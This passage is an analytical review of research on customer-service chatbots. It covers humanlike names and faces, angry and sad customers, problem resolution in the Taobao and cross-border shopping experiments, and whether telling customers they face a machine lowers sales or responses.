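Sad customers were 0.63 stars more satisfied with the humanlike bot (p < 0.01), a larger difference than the drop among angry customers. The researchers had expected sad customers not to retaliate, because sadness makes people passive while anger makes them act. That explains the lack of a penalty but not the gain. If the humanlike bot raised sad customers' expectations and then disappointed them, they should have been at best indifferent. Something else about the bot, perhaps a sense of company, must have appealed to them enough to outweigh any disappointment.

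Given this result, a company that sorts customers by how negative their messages are would make a mistake with the sad ones, because it would give them the same plain bot as the angry ones.

#### Solving the problem

The second experiment used a different story, in which the customer can't find out whether a camera has a certain feature or when it will arrive. All 365 participants (after exclusions) read the angry version. The researchers varied whether the bot answered both questions or left them open.

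When the bot gave customers the answer, having a name and a face made no difference to how they rated the company. When it didn't, the humanlike bot lowered the company's rating by 0.78 points (p < 0.01). This fits the argument well, since a customer who gets the answer has no unmet expectation to punish the company for. However, the test of whether the humanlike bot's effect depended on the outcome fell slightly short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07).

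Crolic and colleagues expected the problem to fade as bots improved. Their simulated bots worked largely through drop-down menus.

The experiment also included a bot called Jamie that wrote in the first person but had no portrait. On a seven-point scale of humanlikeness, a separate group rated the plain bot 2.38, Jamie without a portrait 4.14 and Jamie with one 4.39, so the name and wording accounted for nearly all of the increase. But they accounted for only about half of the drop in company evaluations, which fell from 5.06 to 4.69 with the name and wording, and then to 4.28 with the portrait. Neither step was significant on its own, so this pattern may be noise. If it isn't, the portrait lowered evaluations in some way that the humanlikeness scale doesn't capture.

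#### How angry the angry participants were

Before the first experiment, the researchers asked 50 people how angry each story would make them. The angry story scored 6.06 out of 7, but the neutral one still scored 5.46, which isn't surprising because it described a new camera that arrives broken. The customers given the neutral story were therefore quite angry too, yet they showed no sign of minding the humanlike bot.

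The researchers did find a penalty in the later experiments, which used the other camera story. The angry version of that story scored 5.46 for anger, the same as the neutral version of the earlier one. Different people rated the two stories, so the scores aren't perfectly comparable. Still, if the same level of anger left customers indifferent to Jamie in one experiment and made them punish the company in the next, something besides anger was probably involved.

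The company's earlier behaviour, rather than anger, may explain the lower satisfaction. In the angry stories, but not the neutral ones, the company leaves customers on hold and passes them from one employee to another. Participants who read the angry stories were angrier, but they also had more evidence that the company wastes people's time. After that, a cheerful bot called Jamie may seem insulting even to someone who isn't especially angry.

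The strength of the statistics is also a concern. The claim that anger, or the shortfall, changes the bot's effect rests on five interaction tests, with p-values of 0.05 in the chat records and 0.02, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.04 in the experiments. Even if the true effects were as large as the estimates, each test would have had only slightly more than a 50% chance of reaching 0.05, so five results at or near that threshold would be unlikely. The true penalty is probably smaller than the half-star or 0.8 points in the table. It is probably not zero, though, because the direction was the same for three different outcomes, and Hadi's early account also shows angry customers rating the company lower with the humanlike bot (3.52 against 4.12).

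### Whether expectations explain the penalty

In the third experiment, the researchers asked 171 people before the chat what they expected from the bot, and asked them afterwards how it had done, using matching questions such as whether it would take action and be proactive.

| | Expected beforehand | Judged afterwards | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bot | 4.94 | 4.09 | 0.85 |
| Humanlike bot | 5.50 | 3.88 | 1.62 |

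The name and the face raised expectations by 0.56 points (p = 0.01). They did not clearly change how people judged the bot afterwards, which makes sense because both bots did the same job. The gap between expectations and later judgments was nearly twice as large for the humanlike bot, mostly because expectations were higher. Calm people's expectations rose too, as they should if the argument is right.

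It is less clear that the shortfall lowered purchase intentions. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the humanlike bot's effect on purchase intention passed through expectations. Among angry participants the estimate was 0.0675, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0012 to 0.1707, which only just excludes zero. Among calm participants it was 0.0396, and the interval included zero.

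The argument depends on a real difference between the results for angry and calm participants. The estimated difference was 0.0279, with an interval from −0.0778 to 0.1562, so the data are compatible with expectations mattering just as much to calm people. Crolic and colleagues acknowledge that this difference was not significant and rely on the separate result for angry participants.

That result is also small. The humanlike bot lowered angry people's purchase intention by 0.84 points, and if the researchers coded the two bots as 0 and 1 in the usual way, expectations account for less than a tenth of that drop. The positive sign is also puzzling, because it fits the argument only if the plain bot had the higher code. If the humanlike bot had it, the analysis would mean that people who expected more from the bot were more inclined to buy. That wouldn't be surprising, since optimistic people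 probably buy more, but it is the reverse of the theory.

The fourth experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed participants' expectations instead of only measuring them. All 302 participants read the angry story. Half also got a warning that the bot would do its best but was "just a bot", and that said "please don't get your hopes too high".

Without the warning, people expected more from Jamie than from the plain bot (5.34 vs. 4.53) and rated the company lower after meeting Jamie. With the warning, expectations were about the same for the two bots (3.73 and 3.83), and so were the company's ratings. This fits the argument that humanlike bots lower ratings by raising expectations.

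The plain bot's results fit less well. The warning lowered customers' expectations of it too, so that it slightly exceeded them instead of falling slightly short, yet the company's rating fell from 4.63 to 4.25. The drop may be due to chance. If it is real, warning customers that a bot may not be much use lowers satisfaction in itself, and helps overall only when the bot's appearance has led them to expect too much. The plain bot with no warning received the highest rating in the experiment.

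### Bots that fail completely

*When Chatbots Cause Trouble* (Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, 2025) found something close to the opposite. In three experiments, the researchers showed people a conversation in which a service agent fails to make a booking. They then measured brand avoidance, or how strongly people wanted to stay away from the company, on a seven-point scale where higher scores mean more avoidance. The humanlike bot had a name and a picture.

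| Setting | Participants | Less humanlike bot | Humanlike bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant booking | 286 business students in Asia | 5.95 | 5.62 |
| Restaurant booking | 169 people in the United Kingdom | 5.46 | 5.12 |
| Doctor's appointment | 176 patients at a hospital in South Asia | 4.66 | 3.46 |

The humanlike bot did better each time. In the student experiment, participants who saw a human employee fail in the same way wanted to avoid the restaurant least (5.31).

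The advantage appeared only when the booking was important. Students who imagined booking an anniversary dinner rated the less humanlike bot more harshly (6.02 against 5.61), but the kind of agent made no clear difference for an ordinary dinner. At the hospital, patients imagined booking a follow-up for either bypass surgery or a toothache. The gap was about two points for the surgery (5.07 against 3.04) and not significant for the toothache.

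The bot's tone mattered too. In the second and third experiments, some bots wrote in a sociable style, with phrases such as "Yes, Dear. Happy to help", and others used a businesslike tone. With the businesslike tone, the two bots scored about the same both in the British sample (5.33 and 5.24) and at the hospital (3.87 and 3.58).

Most of the difference at the hospital came from the less humanlike bot doing badly when it was sociable. Its brand avoidance score was 5.27 with the sociable style and 3.87 with the businesslike one, while the humanlike bot's score hardly changed (3.34 and 3.58). Kuanr and colleagues recommend humanlike bots because they soften the effect of a failure. The hospital figures suggest only that patients dislike a less humanlike bot that talks to them affectionately and then fails to book their appointment.

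As the researchers acknowledge, the participants looked at screenshots instead of using a bot. The hospital patients were also split across eight versions, about 22 people in each, so the most striking gap (5.88 against 2.88, after surgery and with a sociable tone) is based on about 40 people.

### Whether both findings can hold

The two teams' results are more alike than their conclusions. Crolic and colleagues found no clear difference between the bots among calm customers, and Kuanr and colleagues found none when the bot was businesslike or the request was unimportant. The two teams disagree about upset customers, and they used different methods to upset them.

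The company had already angered the camera customers before they met the bot, while the restaurant and hospital customers had no grievance until the bot failed them. Kuanr and colleagues attribute their results to psychological distress, which includes worry and sadness as well as anger. A patient who can't get an appointment after heart surgery is probably more frightened than vengeful, and may resemble the sad customers in the camera experiments, who preferred Jamie by 0.63 stars. The camera experiments therefore include a result in the same direction as the hospital one.

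Kuanr and colleagues measured anger at the hospital, using questions from Crolic and colleagues, and concluded that it didn't explain the difference between the bots. They tested whether one bot made people angrier than the other, whereas Crolic and colleagues ask whether people who are already angry react differently to the same bot. Angry people could react differently even if both bots provoke equal anger. The hospital result also calls for some caution, because the article prints the same estimate, standard error and interval for the anger test and for a different test.

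The comparison weakens the expectancy explanation more than it weakens the evidence for the penalty itself. If higher expectations cause the penalty, customers should judge a failing human employee most harshly, because a person should raise expectations more than any chatbot. In the restaurant experiment, they judged the human most leniently. The explanation could still hold if expectations need time to form. Jamie's customers saw the name, said what they expected and then typed their problem, whereas the restaurant's customers saw the whole failed conversation at once and may not have formed any expectations.

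Blame may be a better explanation of why people are more forgiving of some agents. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Pavone, Munzel and Meyer-Waarden (2023) report three experiments in which customers blamed the company more when a chatbot failed than when a person did, because they didn't think a chatbot had intentions or control over what happened. They suggest that a humanlike appearance might reduce that blame. But in the camera experiments, angry customers rated the company lower when the bot looked human. Both effects could occur if a face encourages people to hold the bot responsible, but customers who already have a grievance against the company still blame the company.

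Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Empathy Mitigate the Impact of Customer Anger on Satisfaction?*, tested anger, humanlike features and empathy in one experiment. Anger lowered satisfaction, and empathy features reduced the damage but humanlike features didn't. This is a milder finding than that of Crolic and colleagues, who found that humanlike features made angry customers less satisfied, not just that they failed to help. It suggests that a company hoping to calm angry customers should work on what the bot says about their problem before choosing its portrait.

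Neither team ran a direct test, which would measure customers' expectations and then put angry and worried customers through the same live chat with a bot that sometimes fails completely. For now, their advice conflicts in settings such as a hospital's booking line, where some callers are anxious about their hearts and others are angry because they have already lost an appointment twice. Kuanr and colleagues would give both groups a humanlike bot, while Crolic and colleagues would keep it away from the angry ones. A humanlike bot that admits at the start what it can't do is a reasonable compromise, since that warning removed the penalty among angry customers in the camera experiment, though the experiment did not involve medical appointments.

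## The case that solving the problem matters more than seeming human

In the camera experiments, the bot's name and portrait made no difference to how people rated the company when the bot answered the customer's questions. The third position on humanlike cues holds that this result is typical. On this view, customers contact a company to get a problem solved, and they judge the service by whether that happened and how long it took. If so, humanlike cues should matter little among bots that do the job equally well, and when a humanlike bot pleases or annoys customers, the reason is usually how well it does the job.

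Showing that competence matters is much easier than showing that presentation doesn't. The largest field experiments on language models in customer service vary what the service can do, but not the bot's name, face or manner. They can measure how much a capable bot is worth to a company, but not whether a friendlier version would be worth more.

### Why customers avoid chatbots

In the survey by Kagan and colleagues, chatbots resolved fewer than half of requests, but 77% to 79% of chatbot users waited less than a minute for service, compared with 24% to 33% of people who dealt with a live agent.

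Quick access can make up for a lot of failures. Suppose that trying the bot takes *b* minutes, that the bot succeeds with probability *p*, and that waiting for an employee and talking to them takes *L* minutes. The average times are:

Employee only = *L*

Bot first = *b* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

The bot saves time on average whenever *p* is greater than *b* ÷ *L*. If the bot takes 2 minutes (*b*) and the employee takes 10 (*L*), a bot that solves only 38% of requests (*p*, here the middle of the range in the survey) brings the average down to 8.2 minutes. Someone who cared only about time would therefore choose this bot over having none, even though it fails to solve most requests.

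Kagan and colleagues tested whether people choose the service option that saves them time. Participants in their online experiments picked between a live agent and a chatbot under various waits and success rates, then sat through three of their choices in real time before getting paid. Even when the bot was faster on average, the share choosing it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than it would have been if people had chosen only to save time.

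Most of this reluctance was unrelated to machines. When the researchers removed the labels "chatbot" and "live agent" but kept the steps the same, people still avoided the channel that might fail and send them to a second queue. Restoring the labels lowered the chatbot's share by only 0 to 10 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant only in the version with longer waits (80 seconds on average instead of 40).

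The researchers also compared a bot and a person with the same speed and success rate. In one test 56 of 113 people chose the person, and in another 49 of 100 did. These splits are what we would expect if solving the problem matters more than seeming human, although samples of that size could miss a preference of several points either way. The conversations were also just prompts to click through. In a later version, research assistants played the live agents in a real chat, and people's aversion to the bot became somewhat stronger, so people may value the human label more when a real person is behind it.

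Kagan and colleagues then looked for ways to get more people to use the bot, none of which involved making it seem human. Showing the average time for each channel raised the bot's share by up to 20 points when waits were long, but did little when they were short. When waits were short, people chose a bot that told them when it couldn't handle a request 5 to 10 points more often than one that always offered a solution, right or wrong. This difference didn't appear when waits were long. People also chose the bot more often if its failure would put them in a shorter queue for an employee. The researchers estimate that such measures could cut staffing costs by up to 19.7% in moderately busy systems.

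These experiments measure which channel customers choose, not how satisfied they are with it, so they answer only part of the question. But they suggest that a company with an unpopular bot should look at how often the bot fails, and what happens afterward, before redesigning the avatar.

### Bots that perform as well as people

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison at equal performance. It pooled 146 studies, published between 2003 and 2024, in which people dealt with either a computer agent or a person who performed equally well. On average, people were about as satisfied with the interaction in both cases and about as willing to interact again.

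People still saw the computer agents as less competent and less likeable, even though they performed as well as the humans. The gap in likeability was medium-sized in service encounters. It wasn't significant in studies where the agent and the person looked alike, so a humanlike appearance may well make people like an agent somewhat more. But this didn't lead to greater satisfaction on average.

The results behind this average varied widely between studies, and many of the studies involved games, lessons or imagined scenarios rather than customer service. A customer disputing a bill could easily react differently from a student playing a game.

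According to Astvansh's summary in *Insights from Customers' Chats with Bots and Human Agents*, Castelo and colleagues (2023) found that customers rated service from a bot lower because they believed the company was saving money at their expense. The difference disappeared if the company passed on some of the savings as a discount, and customers rated the bot higher than a person if it gave better service. If that is right, customers' apparent dislike of bots is partly a dislike of getting a bad deal, which giving the bot a human name doesn't change.

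### What an answer is worth to a shop

Shoppers with an unanswered question are a good test of a chatbot's competence, because many of them will buy if they get the answer. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments at a large cross-border shopping platform. In most of them the AI worked in the background, for example by refining search queries or translating for human agents. It talked with shoppers only in the pre-sale chatbot experiment, which ran in September and October 2023.

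The 44,614 shoppers in the main comparison had contacted the platform with a question before buying. They would normally have got an automatic notice that no service was available, because the platform kept its human agents for problems after a sale. About a third still got the notice, and the rest got a chatbot built on a language model that answered in the shopper's own language. Fang and colleagues also made comparisons with human agents and with a combined service in which people took over questions the AI couldn't resolve.

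| Comparison | Share of shoppers who bought | Sales per shopper |
|---|---|---|
| AI vs. no service | +1.3 points | +16.3% |
| AI with human backup vs. no service | +1.8 points | +25.0% |
| AI vs. human agents | −0.1 points (not significant) | +3.7% (not significant) |
| AI with human backup vs. human agents | +0.4 points (not significant) | +11.5% (p < 0.1) |

The 16.3% gain comes from customers getting an answer instead of a notice, so it mostly reflects how bad the old service was. The comparison with human agents is more informative. The AI's effect on the share of customers who bought could be anywhere from about 0.6 percentage points worse to 0.4 points better than theirs, a narrow range. Human agents raised that share by about 1.4 points over no service, and the AI achieved nearly all of that increase. The advantage of AI with human backup over human agents alone is less certain, because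 it only just meets a loose standard of statistical significance.

The shoppers don't seem to have regretted their purchases. They returned products about as often as other shoppers, and the share of favourable product reviews rose by 4.5%, though the rise could be due to chance (p < 0.10).

In the repeat of the clothing experiment, humanlike cues raised conversion by about 5 points, almost four times the 1.3 points that the platform gained from providing a service at all. The settings differ a great deal because the clothing retailer's customers had to complete the sale through the bot, whereas the platform's shoppers could buy without any help. Still, it would be surprising if cues such as a joke and a first name usually raised conversion more than answering customers' questions does.

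### The Taobao experiment

The platform's results support the view that solving the problem matters more than seeming human, but those from Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace, fit it less well. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment there with a language-model agent that handled customers' problems itself.

Taobao's customers first dealt with a scripted bot, which passed whatever it couldn't solve to a human worker. In August 2024 the company randomly chose 302 of 647 workers to supervise a new automated agent, which took over their more standardised chats. The workers watched these chats and stepped in when an algorithm alerted them or when they expected a problem. The other 345 workers handled all their chats themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the agent started. Only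 5.8% of the chats were of a kind the agent could take.

The researchers estimated the effects by comparing how each group's results changed after the agent started (standard errors in brackets):

| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within a week | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the AI | about −15% | +2.3 points (1.5) | −0.41 (0.11) |
| Not suitable, handled by people | −1.8% | +0.2 points (0.4) | +0.09 (0.03) |
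| All | −3.2% | +0.3 points (0.4) | +0.06 (0.03) |

A repeat contact, in which the customer comes back about the same issue, suggests that the chat hadn't solved it. The AI made chats faster and had no clear effect on repeat contacts, although an hour-by-hour version of the analysis found a significant rise of 2.5 points. Ratings for the chats suited to the AI fell by 0.41 points.

The ratings of the workers' other chats rose slightly, because supervising the AI left them more time for these. The workers switched away to other customers less often. These chats were the majority, so the company's average rating didn't fall. A firm can therefore introduce a bot that its users dislike without lowering its overall score.

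#### Chats that the AI finished alone

Wang and colleagues then divided the AI's chats by outcome. They matched each with a similar chat that a worker had handled from the start, based on details such as the type of problem and how upset the customer was in the opening message.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.86 |
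| The algorithm called in a worker because the problem was beyond the AI | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.01 |
| A worker stepped in without an alert | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| The algorithm called in a worker because the customer was upset or doubtful | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

The durations differ from the published percentages because the researchers measured duration on a logarithmic scale and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which works only for small changes. They report the coefficient of −0.646 for chats that the AI finished alone as a fall of 64.6%, but it means that these chats lasted 52% as long as the matched ones (*e*<sup>−0.646</sup>), a fall of 48%.

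When a problem was too hard for the AI and a worker took over, customers were as satisfied as if they had dealt with a person throughout, even though the chat took longer. This is what we would expect if solving the problem matters more than seeming human, since somebody still solved the problem.

The chats that the AI finished alone are much harder to reconcile with this case. Customers came back about as often as those who had dealt with a person, and their chats took half the time, yet they rated the service 0.86 points lower. If they rated only speed and resolution, their ratings should have been higher. The drop is bigger than the half-star that angry camera customers took off for a humanlike bot, and it accounts for about two-thirds of the total fall in the AI's ratings (35% × 0.86 = 0.30, out of 0.45 across the four groups).

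The way the researchers sorted the chats doesn't explain this result, because it should make the AI look better than it was. The AI group contains only chats that went smoothly enough that nobody stepped in, while the matched human chats include some that went badly.

A defender of the position could say that repeat contacts are a poor measure of whether the AI solved the problem, because customers who give up don't come back either. The objection is reasonable, but it only works if many customers gave up, and just enough of them to hide the AI's failures almost exactly.

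Wang and colleagues think the likely cause is a difference in communication style between the AI and the workers. If so, manner matters a good deal even when the outcome is the same, and the position is wrong as it stands. But customers may dislike a style for reasons other than a lack of humanlike cues. In a sample chat in the appendix, a customer had paid 653 for a product and received a refund of only 598. The AI called the customer "Dear" and said that it was deeply sorry, but it answered that there was no issue with the refund. The worker who took over also said "Dear", but found the missing service fee and refunded it. The AI was warm enough in this chat, but it failed to notice the missing 55.

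Wang and colleagues also don't say whether customers knew they were talking to an AI. The agent took over at the point where customers would normally have reached a person, and the researchers mention that its failures could raise doubts about the "identity or competence" of whoever was helping. This suggests at least some customers weren't sure. The lower ratings could therefore reflect the AI's style, a suspicion that it was a machine, or annoyance at not getting the person they expected, and the experiment can't separate these.

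#### Customers who got upset

The figures for upset customers look worst of all, but they need more caution. These customers were selected because they had become frustrated with the AI or started to doubt it. The human chats used for comparison were matched only on having similar openings, and many of those customers will have stayed calm. The comparison would therefore show a gap even if the AI annoyed only customers who would have been annoyed anyway.

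After taking over from the AI, workers sent upset customers an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 when the problem was too hard for the AI. They were just as empathetic with upset customers, but they proposed weaker solutions and took less initiative, according to a language model that scored the chats. The weaker help fits these customers' poor ratings and the rise in repeat contacts.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers had decided these customers could not be satisfied. Timing may have contributed, since the algorithm tended to bring in workers late in the chat, when customers were already upset. Workers who stepped in on their own did so earlier. Their customers were less likely to come back than if a person had handled the whole chat (−3.2 points, p < 0.1), but those customers still gave lower ratings.

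#### An assistant for human workers

Alibaba ran another experiment in which customers dealt only with human workers, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested messages. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the assistant made chats faster and raised ratings, but didn't significantly change how often customers came back within three days. Workers who had it replied faster and took the lead more often, and their customers had to write less and upload fewer pictures.

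Ratings therefore moved in opposite directions in the two Taobao experiments, with no clear change in repeat contacts in either. This rules out the narrowest form of the position, that only the solution counts. Customers also care how much work they have to do and whether the other side is paying attention. A plain bot with no name or avatar could meet both needs. A more defensible form of the position is that the quality of the help, including how much effort the conversation takes, matters more than humanlike cues.

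The workers who had the best ratings before the experiment got lower ratings with the assistant, and their customers contacted customer service again more often. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted these workers' routines.

### Whether better bots would end the penalty for seeming human

If humanlike bots annoy angry customers by raising expectations that they can't meet, it seems natural to think that better bots will solve the problem. Whether they will depends on how satisfaction responds to expectations. In the simplest version of the theory, it rises steadily with the difference between the two:

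Satisfaction = *k* × (performance − expectation)

Here *k* is how strongly customers react to that difference. The name and portrait raised expectations by 0.56 points in the camera experiments, so the equation puts satisfaction with the humanlike bot *k* × 0.56 below satisfaction with the plain one when both perform equally well. If both bots perform better, satisfaction rises but the gap stays the same.

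The penalty for seeming human shrinks only if falling short of expectations lowers satisfaction more than doing well raises it. This might be true of angry customers, who have less reason to blame anybody if nothing goes wrong. The camera experiment on solved and unsolved problems supports this, since the penalty disappeared when the bot answered the questions. The humanlike bot in that experiment fell about 1.6 points short of expectations.

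As bots improve, however, customers will expect more of them, including those without names, and could be just as disappointed when one can't cancel a contract. If a plain bot's fluent writing already makes people expect a lot, though, adding a human name may raise expectations by much less than 0.56 points. The penalty for seeming human would then shrink because plain bots raised expectations nearly as much, not because customers had become more forgiving.

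Neither the Taobao experiment nor the one on the cross-border platform compared a humanlike version of the AI with a plain one, so they can't settle whether solving the problem matters more than seeming human. The Taobao result suggests that solving the problem doesn't guarantee good ratings. The most informative experiment would vary both the bot's humanlike cues and what it can do, with real customers. I'd guess the penalty shrinks most for simple requests, where a good bot rarely fails, and lasts longest for disputes, where even a perfect bot may have to disappoint people.

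### From scripted bots to language-model agents

Some findings about scripted bots don't depend on the technology, so they should carry over to newer bots. People in the channel-choice experiments disliked the risk of having to start again with somebody else, and they will presumably still dislike it as long as bots fail often enough to matter. The failure rate has changed, but it is surprisingly hard to find out what it is now.

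The available figures measure different things. The survey's resolution rate for chatbots is based on what customers remembered and doesn't distinguish between scripted bots and language models. Astvansh studied 478,781 chats from 2020 and 2021 at an American shoe retailer with a basic scripted bot. Of the customers who started with the bot, 22% ended up with a human agent, most notably for questions about shipping and payment. The other 78% didn't necessarily get what they wanted, since some will have given up. At Taobao, the language-model agent handled only standardised chats and finished 35% of them without help, which is about 2% of all chats.

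The Taobao figure doesn't show the limit of what such agents can do, because it comes from a system that Alibaba built in the first half of 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. That agent used a language model to work out what the customer wanted and to hold the conversation, but its solutions came from the same standard procedures that the human workers followed. Its low ratings are better evidence of how customers react to an AI in place of a person than of how many problems a current agent can solve.

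Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, was cautious about full automation in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. She believes the systems are improving but said "the technology is just not there yet." The article also describes how Klarna, a payments company, replaced most of its customer service staff with AI in 2024 and later brought people back because the AI struggled with complex problems. The school's account shows that early automation went too far at one firm, but it doesn't include a resolution rate.

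More recent evidence consists mostly of surveys. Gartner (2026), a research firm, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that only 27% were willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. People are often more forgiving than they say they will be, especially if the bot is the quickest way to get an answer. But if even half of the rest mean it, a company that launches a weak bot will struggle to win those customers back with a better one.

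*People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026) reports on a survey by Qualtrics, a company that sells customer research software. Nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, about four times the rate for AI in general. Roughly four in five did see some benefit, so the results are milder than the coverage suggests.

Bain & Company's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don't Let Go* (2025) argues that capability is no longer the main obstacle, because customers resist a machine's answer on complex matters even when the machine can handle them. Bain has a commercial interest in giving this kind of advice, but the paper points to a real gap in the case for putting problem-solving first. A bot that rightly refuses a refund has done its job, but customers may accept the refusal more readily from a person, who can explain it and might make an exception.

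Companies are now letting some AI agents grant customers' requests. In *When AI Decides*, Fang, Yuan and Zhang studied an AI that offered partial refunds without requiring customers to return the product, in a randomised experiment with nearly a million people. Such an agent can settle a complaint on the spot, which the bot in the camera experiments couldn't do, however friendly it looked.

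## Whether the gain depends on customers not knowing they face a machine

The clothing retailer never told Teddy's customers that Teddy was a program, so some of them may have thought an employee was helping them sell their clothes. If humanlike bots sell more because of that mistake, the gain should disappear once the company tells customers they are talking to a bot. If customers simply enjoy a friendlier conversation, the company can tell them and keep most of the extra sales.

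Customers might also respond to humanlike cues out of the social habit that Nass and Moon described. Like enjoyment, that habit would persist after disclosure. An experiment that varies disclosure can therefore show whether the cues work only when customers think they're talking to a person, but not whether they work through enjoyment or habit.

The ideal test has four versions of one bot, plain and humanlike, each with and without disclosure. It compares two gains:

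Gain without disclosure = humanlike bot − plain bot, when neither discloses

Gain with disclosure = humanlike bot − plain bot, when both disclose

If humanlike cues work only on customers who take the chatbot for a person, the gain in satisfaction should be about zero when the company tells customers they are talking to a machine. If customers enjoy the cues or respond to them from habit, the gain should be about the same with or without disclosure. The cues could even lower satisfaction after disclosure, if people dislike human mannerisms in something they know to be a machine.

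### Selling loans by telephone

The result companies cite most often comes from an incomplete version of this test. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 6,200 customers of an online financial company in Asia. The customers had good credit scores and had repaid 11 of 12 instalments on a loan. The company phoned to sell them a new loan, with a special offer that lasted 24 hours.

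In *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, Leeuwis describes an experiment that randomly assigned customers to six groups. Employees from the best fifth of the sales staff called one group, and employees from the worst fifth called another. A voice bot called the other four. It told one group that it was a machine before the conversation, one at the end of it, one after the customer had decided, and one never. The bot had a female voice with carefully tuned pitch and speed, and 97% of customers didn't notice that they were talking to a machine.

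The undisclosed bot sold as many loans as the best staff and four times as many as inexperienced workers. When the bot disclosed before the conversation that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, to about 20 loans for every 100 the undisclosed bot sold. This put it level with the worst staff.

#### How the hang-ups count

More than 56% of customers hung up after the early disclosure. Luo and colleagues calculated the purchase rate over all call attempts, including those that ended this way. That is the right choice for a company deciding whether to disclose, because the company loses the sale when a customer hangs up.

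Hang-ups explain only part of the fall in sales. If the 44% who stayed on the line had bought at the usual rate, sales would have dropped by 56%. They dropped by about 80%, so those who stayed bought at roughly 46% of the usual rate (20.3 ÷ 44). These customers were presumably more patient or more interested than those who hung up, which makes the low figure more striking. Luo and colleagues also found that the result held after they adjusted for hang-ups.

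Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The bot was equally competent in every version, so the disclosure alone changed their opinion.

#### What the loan calls can settle

In this setting, about four-fifths of the sales depended on customers not knowing they were talking to a machine. Every version of the bot had the same warm voice, so if customers had bought because they liked the voice, the openly automated bot would have kept most of its sales. But Luo and colleagues didn't include a bot that sounded like a machine, so the experiment can't show what a humanlike voice adds once customers know.

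It is also an experiment in cold selling. The customers hadn't asked for a call and had no problem to solve, so they lost nothing by hanging up. Somebody who opens a chat about a wrong phone bill has a reason to stay. But people with a reason to call also hang up. An answering service, which has an interest in the result, reports through the International Franchise Association that callers abandon about 4% of calls answered by people and up to nearly 25% of those answered by a declared AI.

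Telling customers late that they are dealing with a machine isn't much of a solution. Disclosure after the customer's decision hardly reduced sales, but this was almost inevitable, because it could affect only customers willing to go back on what they had just agreed to. Disclosure at the end of the conversation reduced sales more.

The bot followed a highly structured script, and few customers in 2019 had spoken to a convincing one. Luo and colleagues found that previous experience with AI reduced the harm from disclosure. Leeuwis reports that experienced customers bought more when the bot disclosed early, which goes beyond what Luo and colleagues claim. The harm is probably smaller now that so many people use AI.

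### Offering loads to truck drivers

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, came much closer to the four-version test. They worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese freight-matching platform whose voice bot phones truck drivers, describes a load and asks whether they can take it.

The researchers randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to six versions of the call. The control bot spoke smoothly and didn't disclose that it was a machine. The other five versions added disclosure alone, interjections such as "well" and "mm-hmm", fillers such as "um" and "that, uh", both interjections and fillers, or all three. *Online Appendix to "Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design"* gives the results for 10,703 drivers. The table shows differences from the control bot in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

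| Version | Driver responded | Driver willing to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | −11.1 (1.1) | +0.8 (1.7) |
| Interjections | +5.6 (1.1) | +10.1 (1.6) |
| Fillers | +7.3 (1.1) | +19.7 (1.7) |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 (1.1) | +13.3 (1.6) |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (1.1) | +15.0 (1.6) |

In its greeting, the bot disclosed that it was a machine, so drivers couldn't know this until they answered. Whether a driver counted as having "responded" must therefore depend on what the driver did after hearing the greeting. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* describes drivers as more likely to hang up when the bot disclosed this.

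#### What disclosure cost

Disclosure lowered the plain bot's response rate by 11.1 points. For the humanlike bot, the cost is the difference between the last two rows:

Cost of disclosure with the cues = 7.3 − 1.8 = 5.5 points

Xu and colleagues also compared these two versions directly and got the same figure, with a standard error of 1.0. If the cues had worked only by fooling drivers, disclosure should have hurt the humanlike bot's results more than the plain bot's, because the gain from the cues would have disappeared too. Instead, the drop was about half as large for the humanlike bot.

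Part of this is an artefact of high response rates. About 85% of drivers responded to the control bot and about 93% to the bot with both cues. When nearly everybody responds, the same deterrent moves the percentage less. The researchers' logistic regression avoids this problem by using odds, the number who responded divided by the number who didn't. Disclosure cut those odds by about half for both bots. The cues added a separate benefit of about the same size whether or not the bot disclosed. They didn't reduce the effect of disclosure, although the percentages seem to suggest they did.

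The humanlike cues raised willingness to take the load by 13.3 points when the bot didn't disclose that it was a machine and by 14.2 points when it did (15.0 − 0.8). Enjoyment or habit would produce this pattern, and it is strong evidence that the cues can work without drivers mistaking the bot for a person. Disclosure made no clear difference to willingness, either for the plain bot or for the humanlike one (+1.7 points, standard error 1.7).

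Disclosure lost 11 drivers in every 100 without losing any willing ones, most likely because the drivers who hung up weren't going to take the load anyway. Among drivers who responded, willingness was 7.5 points higher when the plain bot disclosed, because roughly the same number of willing drivers made up a larger share of a smaller group. A company that studies only completed calls might wrongly conclude that disclosure makes drivers more willing.

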